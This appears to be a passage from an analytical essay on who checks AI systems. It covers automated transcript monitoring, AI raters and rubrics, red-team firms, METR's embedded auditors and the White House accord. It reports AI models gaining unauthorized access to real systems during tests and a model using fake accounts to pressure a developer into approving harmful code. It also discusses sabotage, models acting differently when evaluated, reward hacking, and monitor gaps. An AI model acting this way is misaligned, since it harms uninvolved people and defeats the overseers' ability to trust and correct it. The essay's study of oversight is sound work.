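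These cases show that an organization can have a serious gap in its oversight for months without any sign of it in its daily work. They don't show that an approval queue would have worked better, since a person who had already approved hundreds of harmless form submissions might have approved the false tip too. They also don't give a failure rate, because Anthropic didn't publish how many comparable tasks had gone well.

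Such gaps are hard to find afterwards, as an earlier investigation showed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of Claude's work, but the search missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January.

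Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 4,000 working years to review all 481 million, and nearly 80 to review just the flagged ones.

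People could not have done this work, but using Claude to review Claude risks missing what the original model also failed to recognise. The search found the four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. A stronger test would be to hide new incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and measure how many the search finds.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company reports that its new tools blocked all the cases in the October disclosure in testing. This test was necessary but easy, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like.

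### How these changes compare with earlier ones

The four replacements that recurred in factories and offices appear here too, though rarely all at once. The mental health company Grow Therapy combined them most fully in overseeing its AI coach, which patients can use between therapy appointments. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations without a clinician reading each one.

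Psychologists first wrote instructions that bar the coach from diagnosing patients or recommending medication. The company then tested the coach in simulated conversations, including one in which a patient asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking extra doses of a prescribed drug. In real conversations, a second model checks each message for signs of danger. If it finds a serious one, it pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the patient's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

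A separate model scores every conversation for qualities such as safety and empathy. Clinicians read the safety alerts first, along with many of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations. This sample matters most for finding unknown problems, because without it no clinician would read a serious conversation that both models misjudged.

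The clinicians found that the safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and that the coach tended to take a patient's side in arguments with other people. The company changed the system in response, and later checks showed fewer needless interruptions. Several of the researchers work for Grow Therapy, and nobody can tell from the faults clinicians caught how many crises everyone missed. Even so, this arrangement is a much more careful replacement for full review than telling users to watch the AI themselves.

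Claude Code has most of the same parts. Its models resist many attacks before any check runs, the classifier handles routine decisions, and the developer steps in after repeated blocks. Anthropic introduced the check to volunteers first and business customers later, much as Microsoft tested software on a few users before releasing it to everyone. Anthropic also measured what the old prompts caught before replacing them, whereas The New York Times did not publicly measure what its copy desk caught before closing it.

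Meta's moderation looks more like the copy desk, because outsiders can see how much human work is disappearing but not whether errors are rising. Code review has changed least in form, but the same reviewers now have more code to check, like factory inspectors on a production line that has doubled its speed.

The new automated checks are also less predictable than the old ones. A check digit on a punched card followed a fixed rule that operators couldn't influence. A classifier has to infer what a user meant. It can make errors, and users can deliberately evade it, so somebody must keep measuring its catch rate.

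The end of the typing pool moved typing from a central group to people's own desks, whereas approval of coding agents' actions has become more centralized in one respect. The check now happens inside the tool, but Anthropic's classifier makes decisions that many developers used to make for themselves. Anthropic can correct a mistake in the classifier for everyone at once, but until it notices the mistake, everyone who relies on the classifier has the same gap in protection.

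## Annotation pools and AI raters

People in an annotation pool help determine what a model learns to do, whereas those working through a review queue catch the model's mistakes afterward. Software already does much of the grading that annotators used to do, yet Mercor, which recruits people for this work, doubled its valuation in about a year.

### From human choices to a reward model

OpenAI described the standard method in "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) and used a close variant to train the first ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons for training.

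OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The gap between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

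The main model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody needs to read these answers. OpenAI also penalised the main model for straying far from its earlier behaviour, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. Without such a limit, the main model tends to find answers that score well but that people dislike.

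Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, but the reward model could still learn from what their choices had in common.

### Written principles and automatic tests

Anthropic soon removed people from part of this process. In "Constitutional AI" (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of principles, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, such as avoiding harm. It was an early AI rater, a model that grades another model's output in place of a human annotator.

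The AI rater produced about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied about 135,000 for helpfulness. Human judgement about harm stayed in the process, but it came from a few Anthropic staff who wrote the principles once, rather than from a pool of annotators who judged every pair.

Some tasks don't need a rater. "DeepSeek-R1" (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics and programming problems using a program that compared its final mathematical answers with the correct ones and ran its code against tests. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, although nobody had rated its reasoning. DeepSeek avoided a reward model for these problems because a model in long training can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws.

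Automatic tests have flaws too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the agent's code passed its tests even though it ignored customers' refunds. A model trained on those tests would have received a full score for making the same mistake.

Developers are now extending automatic checking to office work. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. In a copy of an accounting program, for example, software could check whether an agent had paid the right invoice, but couldn't easily assess the quality of the agent's memo about it.

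### What an hour of a lawyer's time can grade

Developers grade work such as memos with rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for adding or deducting points. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor's contractors using detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs. An AI rater can also apply a rubric, so an expert only has to write it.

Epoch AI, a research group, describes a suitable task from Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark. An agent must determine whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the GDPR. The agent has files about the breach, but also files about an unrelated client and privacy laws outside the EU. A lawyer might write a rubric like this invented one.

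| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly concludes that the breach exposed personal data | +4 |
| Explains how someone could match customer numbers to names | +3 |
| Applies the definition in Article 4 of the GDPR | +2 |
| Identifies the one exposed file that contains no personal data | +1 |
| Uses facts from the unrelated client's files | −4 |
| Relies on a privacy law from outside the EU | −3 |

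Suppose an answer reaches the right conclusion and applies Article 4, but takes a fact from the wrong client's files. It scores 4 + 2 − 4 = 2 out of 10, even though a hurried reader might have approved it.

If the lawyer takes an hour to write the rubric, it costs $86 at the average rate Mercor advertises. Suppose the developer then runs 20 experiments, each with 10 rounds of training, and its model attempts the task 16 times per round. That produces 3,200 answers. At ten minutes each, grading them would take the lawyer 533 hours and cost about $46,000. At two cents per answer, an AI rater would cost $64, or $150 including the lawyer's hour on the rubric.

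This leaves out the cost of checking the AI rater. Having the lawyer also grade 30 of the answers by hand for comparison would take five more hours and raise the total to $580. The lawyer would spend far more time checking the rater than writing the rubric, but the total would still be little more than 1% of the cost of grading everything by hand. The comparison is worth the extra $430 because a rater that applies one criterion wrongly may repeat the error on all 3,200 answers.

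The rubric also has gaps. For example, it doesn't penalize inventing a court case, so a model could invent one and still score 10. Training would even encourage this if an invented case helped persuade the rater that the answer had met another criterion.

Rubrics also become less useful as models improve. In one common training method, the developer compares a model's attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. If a model passes a task half the time, 16 attempts will almost never all have the same result. If it passes 99% of the time, all 16 will succeed about 85% of the time, and the developer needs a harder task. Cheap grading can therefore increase the demand for new tasks and rubrics, as long as experts can still find work that the model does badly.

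### How well AI raters agree with experts

Rubrics have made AI raters reasonably good substitutes for experts on average. For OpenAI's "HealthBench" (Arora and colleagues, 2025), 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers about health. An AI rater agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. OpenAI's "GDPval" (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to compare professional work such as reports and spreadsheets. Its AI rater agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

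Newer models may do better, but agreement rates don't show whether a rater's mistakes are random or systematic, which matters a great deal in training. Suppose two raters each agree with experts in 80% of comparisons. If the first rater's mistakes are random, they will largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. If the second rater's mistakes all favour longer answers, the main model will learn to write longer answers even when they are worse.

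Bias towards their own work is a particular problem with AI raters. "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better models were at recognising their own text, the more strongly they favoured it. Hiding the author's name may therefore not remove the bias.

The latest models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If a developer used such a model as a rater, it could give low marks to the examples the main model most needed to learn from.

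Two of the six, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, top Epoch's benchmark index. A company that chose an agent by benchmark scores alone could therefore overestimate how well the agent would do the company's work, though one research group's tasks can't show how models would perform in a hospital or a bank.

Using a different company's model as the rater reduces direct self-preference, but the two models may still favor similar answers, since developers train them on much of the same text. A sample of human grades is a better safeguard, provided that people produce them. Cox reported that OpenAI's suppliers dismissed contractors for letting AI do their grading. A developer could therefore pay for human ratings to test its AI rater and unknowingly compare one model with another.

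Human ratings also depend on working conditions. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 American data workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time for each task thought it was often too short for accurate work. An AI rater may therefore outperform a pool of human raters partly because their employers gave them too little time. Outperforming the pool makes the AI a sensible replacement for it under those conditions, but doesn't show that the AI matches careful experts.

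### The layoffs of 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, probably had more people training its Grok chatbot after its September 2025 layoffs than at the start of the year. The layoffs were one of two rounds that year that seemed to show that AI was already replacing human raters. xAI cut at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people on the team, many of them generalists, but it had added about 700 since February. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that the company promised at the same time to expand its team of specialists tenfold.

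xAI's later actions don't settle whether specialists are safer. It advertised for bankers and credit analysts in March 2026, but also made further layoffs that month. In June, it paused hiring of specialists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* adds that the personnel department couldn't keep up with the number of applicants, which suggests that the pause wasn't simply due to a fall in demand. Days later, the team still included hundreds of experts, but a tenfold expansion of an already large group might have produced far more.

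The other layoffs were at GlobalLogic, Google's contractor. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) relays a WIRED report that more than 200 contractors lost their work in August. According to Eastern Mirror (2025), they belonged to a specialist group known as "super raters", and many had master's degrees or doctorates.

GlobalLogic had hired as many as 2,000 super raters, so the cut affected about a tenth of them. According to The Nation (2025), Google may rely on up to 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors, which would make the cut a much smaller share of its total. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that could replace them. But some workers thought they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay and conditions, and GlobalLogic told one worker that the project was winding down. Any of these explanations could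 be true, so the case is weak evidence that an AI rater had already taken over their work.

### How much work Mercor provides

Mercor's growth is better evidence that developers still pay for human judgement. In *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, Riley (2026) reports that the company raised the $750 million on 10 November 2026, at twice its October 2025 valuation. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had said that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June.

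Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, points out that that figure is gross revenue, which counts everything customers pay, including the part that goes to contractors. The $750 million also included an offer to buy employees' shares, and Mercor hasn't said how much was new money for the business.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how many people have steady work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network. But in January, Fortune reported that the company had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year and was paying experts about $2 million a day. Split among five million people, that would be 40 cents each per day. At Mercor's advertised average of $86 an hour, $2 million a day would pay for about 163,000 hours of work a week, or roughly 4,000 full-time jobs.

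The real number of hours could be much higher, because payments have probably grown with revenue and many contractors earn far less than the advertised average. AI Productivity reports rates of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, but $21 for people labelling data for Meta. In late 2025, Mercor abruptly ended a project for Meta called Musen, which employed about 5,000 people, and offered work on a new one at $16 an hour. Mercor said that the new project would supply tasks more steadily.

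A cancelled project can leave thousands of people without work even when spending on annotation is rising. "I was just cut off," one GlobalLogic contractor told WIRED. Mercor lost Meta as a customer after a data breach in spring 2026, but its valuation doubled anyway. Contractors are more exposed than investors because they usually depend on one or two projects, while investors can spread their risk across many customers.

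Even workers with a project may spend much of their time waiting. In the Communications Workers of America survey, the median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week. About a quarter of respondents spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when none were available. Eight unpaid hours would reduce the median worker's effective wage to less than $12 an hour. The union represents people in this work and has an interest in showing bad conditions, but advertised hourly rates clearly leave out unpaid waiting time.

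No public count covers the whole industry, so nobody can say whether the number of human raters is rising or falling. Spending has grown, and the work has shifted from choosing between answers to writing tasks and rubrics. Because an AI rater can use one rubric to grade thousands of answers, the share of grading that people do can fall steeply even while developers hire more people.

### Whether experts will stay in demand

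Foody predicts that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He expects companies outside the AI industry to become major customers, because each will need to know whether an agent can follow the company's policies and use its systems. For each of these customers, Mercor builds a benchmark from the company's actual work, then offers to train a model to do better on it.

His reasoning is plausible. Models fail in different ways at different companies, and the United States has more than 800 occupations to cover. But Foody was announcing a funding round for Mercor, which sells this expertise. An investor at Sapphire Ventures, which had just put money into Mercor, made a similar prediction to Riley. AI developers have been the main buyers so far, so wider demand is mostly a forecast. Mercor would also profit when its tests found faults, since it sells the training to fix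 them, much as Arthur Andersen sold Enron other services while auditing its accounts.

Organizations with less to gain from selling expert labour also use it. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialized data suppliers to create the 206 tasks in their benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that people judge every piece of work in the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, although the index's co-developer, Scale, is in the data business. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that evaluating real tasks took more effort than most standard benchmarks. These examples support Foody's claim that experts are still useful, but a few hundred tasks wouldn't employ many of them for long.

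Developers are also looking for ways to get expert knowledge without paying a pool of annotators. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) describes Meta's decision in April to record its American employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens for examples of how people use computers. Accounts conflict over whether Meta has trained a model on the recordings. If the approach works, employees will supply some of this training data by doing their jobs.

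Spending can also rise while the amount of work falls. Suppose a developer raises its spending from $100 million to $200 million but needs specialists at $120 an hour instead of generalists at $40. It would buy about 1.7 million hours of work, down from 2.5 million. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) discusses whether the highest rates will survive. Even if they do, they will help only people with knowledge that the models lack.

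The move into evaluating companies' agents may also weaken the case for a pool. Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it. An outside accountant can supply the first, but the company's own accountants already have the second. They could write and update the rubrics themselves once the software became easy to use, much as managers took over typing from typists who didn't know the subject. Mercor might still sell them the software or provide outsiders for independent judgements, but neither would require a pool of five million people.

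## Red-team vendors and outside auditors

AI developers first recruited red-teamers, the people who attack their models to find faults, much as they recruited annotators, by gathering a crowd.

### From crowds to specialist firms

For "Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from its models. In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tested eight models in 50-minute sessions. A month later, OpenAI set up a paid network of outside experts, some of whom might work as little as five to ten hours a year.

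Crowds bring many points of view and are good at finding obvious faults, but obvious attacks stop working as models improve. In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in thirty.

Testing a single safeguard can also take a long time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on one Anthropic system, about ten months of full-time work for one person. A specialist firm can keep the same people on such a job, build its own tools and remember what failed last time. Some firms also used volunteers. Lakera, a Swiss company, ran an online game in which players tried to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and used their attempts to improve its security products.

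### Tests that run during development

At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, 1,700 hours of testing would cost $255,000. A developer that repeated the testing after each monthly update to the safeguard would spend about $3 million a year, so it would have good reason to automate it.

In "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" (Perez and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind researchers used one model to write test questions for another and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. In 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, a free tool for automated red-teaming, and said it had cut part of one exercise from weeks to hours.

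Developers have since automated some alignment audits, which look for signs that a model is deceptive or pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives two reasons these audits are hard. People working without AI may not keep up with the number of new models, and nobody knows what an audit has missed.

Planting faults helps with the second problem. In one Anthropic experiment, a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models and identified the three that would sabotage the company's work. Someone who knew there were three would have had a one in ten chance of guessing them at random. The result is encouraging, but these three sabotaged overtly, and a model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

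Automated tests can also become training targets. Anthropic had Claude autonomously train models to improve their scores on public benchmarks for common alignment failures. This may make the models better, but after a model is trained to do well on a benchmark, a high score is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Somebody still has to supply tests that the training didn't use.

### Who bought the testing firms

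Several firms that tested AI systems have become parts of larger companies.

| Announced | Buyer | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI |
| June 2025 | Snyk | Invariant Labs |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera |
| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo |

The first five buyers sell security products. Most of the firms they bought also sold software that blocks attacks, so the buyers could offer a test and a remedy together. This is convenient for customers, but it gives the seller the same conflict of interest that Mercor has from selling both tests and training.

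OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different concern. Companies used Promptfoo's open-source tool to test applications built on many developers' models, and OpenAI planned to build it into its own platform for business agents. A company using that platform may test its agents more often because the tool is already there, but it will also be relying on OpenAI's software to find faults in OpenAI's models.

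These sales are good evidence that routine testing is becoming a feature of other products, but they do little to show that outside red-teaming is ending. The acquired firms mostly served businesses that build on AI models, and a list of acquisitions leaves out firms that stayed independent.

### A contract to find, fix and retest

Apollo Research's two-week pilot with Anthropic is an example of the work developers still buy from outsiders. Apollo's first attacks on auto mode covered broad failures, data leaks and threats to safety. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

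Without a held-out set, the retest could have been badly misleading. Suppose a classifier misses 120 of 1,000 attacks and the developer sees all 120. If the developer writes a rule for each one, the classifier could get a perfect score on the same 1,000 attacks and still miss nearly 120 of the next 1,000.

Auto mode improved on the unseen attacks, catching about half of those it had missed before but missing about 2% of those it had caught. If it had started with 120 misses in 1,000 attacks, it would have caught 60 of them and missed about 18 of the other 880, leaving 78 misses. The new misses would have offset nearly a third of the gain.

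Anthropic reported that the overall miss rate across the shared and held-out sets fell from 12% to 7%. It didn't give a separate rate for the held-out set, which would be a better guide to new attacks. It also didn't report the number of attacks or whether the stronger classifier blocked more harmless actions. If there were only 100 attacks, the fall would amount to five fewer misses.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) shows that the firm also gave advice on design. One question was whether a check should intervene when an agent makes a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Intervening earlier blocks more harmless work but leaves more chances to prevent damage. Apollo had therefore helped shape the changes it then tested. It also sells Watcher, a product for overseeing AI agents, and plans to use lessons from these campaigns to improve it. Neither fact makes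 the result wrong, but a buyer who needed an impartial verdict would do better to hire a second firm for the retest.

A held-out set of attacks is useful only until the developer sees it. Apollo expects to run new campaigns when a developer releases a new version of its check or when models become more dangerous. Automation may reduce the hours each campaign takes, but the developer will still need attacks it hasn't seen.

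### Which part needs an outsider

A developer can easily verify a successful attack by running it again, so it matters little whether an employee, a contractor or a program found it. But when testers report that they found no successful attacks, everyone else has to trust that they were skilled, tried hard and left nothing out.

A failure to break a system is stronger evidence of safety when the vendor has tried more attacks. If 50 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, compared with about 0.1% if 3,000 fail. A vendor that wants to be hired again has some reason to stop at 50. Even 3,000 failures are weak evidence about an attacker who thinks of something new.

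Independence is most valuable in the retest and in deciding what to publish. The developer can do much of the searching itself, and it usually has to make the repairs because it knows the system best.

Some risks also can't be judged by attacking a product from outside. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic to reach that conclusion.

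### What METR could see

Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several, with different levels of access. For the 2025 pilot, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). Both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. An outsider who reviews a report before publication can therefore improve the developer's argument as well as evaluate it.

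METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, covered misalignment, the risk that models would act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

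Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance will weaken as models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

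Reading the internal version of the report changed what the three reviewers thought of Anthropic's monitoring. It included examples missing from the public version that made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. But reading a company's internal argument is very different from inspecting its records, and the reviewers couldn't see evidence that Anthropic had left out of both versions or had never collected.

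Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators moved in and could publish without a company veto. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

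The first results, released on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public risk report described the speedup as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Less than two" is accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

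METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Capability tests alone probably couldn't have settled this disagreement.

However, the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. Because readers couldn't see the redacted evidence, they had to rely more on METR's judgement in the assessment where the auditor had the most access, which makes METR's independence more important.

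In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

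METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence against the first objection, though friendly reviewers might still go easier on a company without noticing it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its supervisors to leave. METR can tell the public that something is wrong, which is valuable, but it can't make Anthropic act.

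### Government evaluators and the White House accord

Governments have also built testing teams. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and in 2024 its American counterpart signed agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These bodies don't rely on developers for income, but they have generally needed developers to give them access to models.

A government tester can also challenge a developer's explanation of a result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by a British government institute in which the model pressured a real developer to approve harmful code. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated.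 If the models behaved better because they knew, their results are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

The incident also shows that outside testing carries its own risks, since the person under pressure had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic disclosed in September that a single outside partner had built all four of the cybersecurity tests in which Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic found the fourth case while preparing transcripts for another outside evaluator, METR.

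The United States is now trying to make outside audits routine through a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

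The accord had no deadlines until the administration's AI task force announced some after meeting the companies on 3 December. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, but there are no penalties for missing the date, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* covers the same meeting. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies have also set a January date for board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

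The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Starting early could give the auditors time to learn how each company works. But a company could choose a firm, agree on an easy set of questions and meet the deadline without learning much about its models. Until the standards exist, outsiders can't tell how demanding an audit is.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) describes an administration that preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

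Some members of Congress want the government itself to evaluate AI models. "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which was law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

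Embedded government evaluators would answer two of Gyges's objections, because the developer couldn't choose them or send them away. They wouldn't solve the shortage of people with the right skills. An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company later may also be reluctant to offend one, even while on a government salary.

### Part of the tools, or a profession

If developers absorb testing into their tools, they gain the advantage of running it on every new version instead of once or twice a year. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, notes that the company disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Daily automated tests might have found such a gap much sooner, while a two-week engagement would have found it only if it came at the right time and the testers looked in the right place.

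A developer that writes the tests, fixes the model and reports the results has a conflict of interest at every step. Its testing software may also share its models' blind spots. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risk from its models. The review may catch errors in the argument, but it can't reassure anyone who doubts Claude.

A standing audit profession would give outsiders a reason to trust an audit that finds no problems. It could set qualifications, require auditors to disclose how many tests they ran, and bar them from auditing work they had advised on. Conflicts of interest would remain as long as developers chose and paid their auditors. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude and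 helps clients adopt it, so an unfavourable finding could hurt that business.

Limited access would also be a problem, because an otherwise independent auditor who can only send prompts to a finished model may miss the evidence that changed METR's view. More access usually brings more redactions, so auditors would need the right to publish their conclusions and to say when those conclusions depend on secret evidence.

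Standards could make audits easier to compare, but they could also encourage box-ticking. An auditor can easily confirm that a company has a safety team, a written procedure and a monitor, but finding out whether the monitor catches anything takes much longer. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Developers can learn to pass repeatable tests, so an auditor would need to keep the method stable and use new test cases each time, as Apollo did in its retest.

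Software is already taking over the repetitive search for faults, and the acquisitions suggest that larger companies will hold much of the market for it. But fresh tests and judgements about confidential evidence are harder to absorb, because their value depends on the developer not controlling them. A vendor that mainly sells hours of manual testing is therefore in a weaker position than one that can show a developer's customers, or a regulator, why they should believe its results.

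## Forecasts of who will check AI

Forecasts about AI oversight can seem to conflict when they concern different things. For example, a forecast that many people will supervise machines for a living is compatible with a forecast that nobody will approve a machine's actions one at a time.

### Supervising machines for a living

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They compare this to industrialization. Most jobs once involved manual labour, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and responding to breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want from an AI system, which is surprisingly hard, as anyone who has outsourced software development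 knows.

They think that a person who must approve every action will usually end up approving them without real scrutiny, or that a less safe competitor without such a rule will win, so they don't defend the review queue. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and safeguards borrowed from engineering, such as circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it crosses a set threshold.

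Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide most of the pressure to control AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. That is plausible for a coding agent that deletes its owner's files. But if a less safe competitor can undercut a company that reviews every action, it can also undercut one that pays for thorough audits, unless customers can tell which company is safer or the competitor has to pay for the harm it causes. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulation to support human control, and their own point about competition suggests that regulation may have to do more than they expect.

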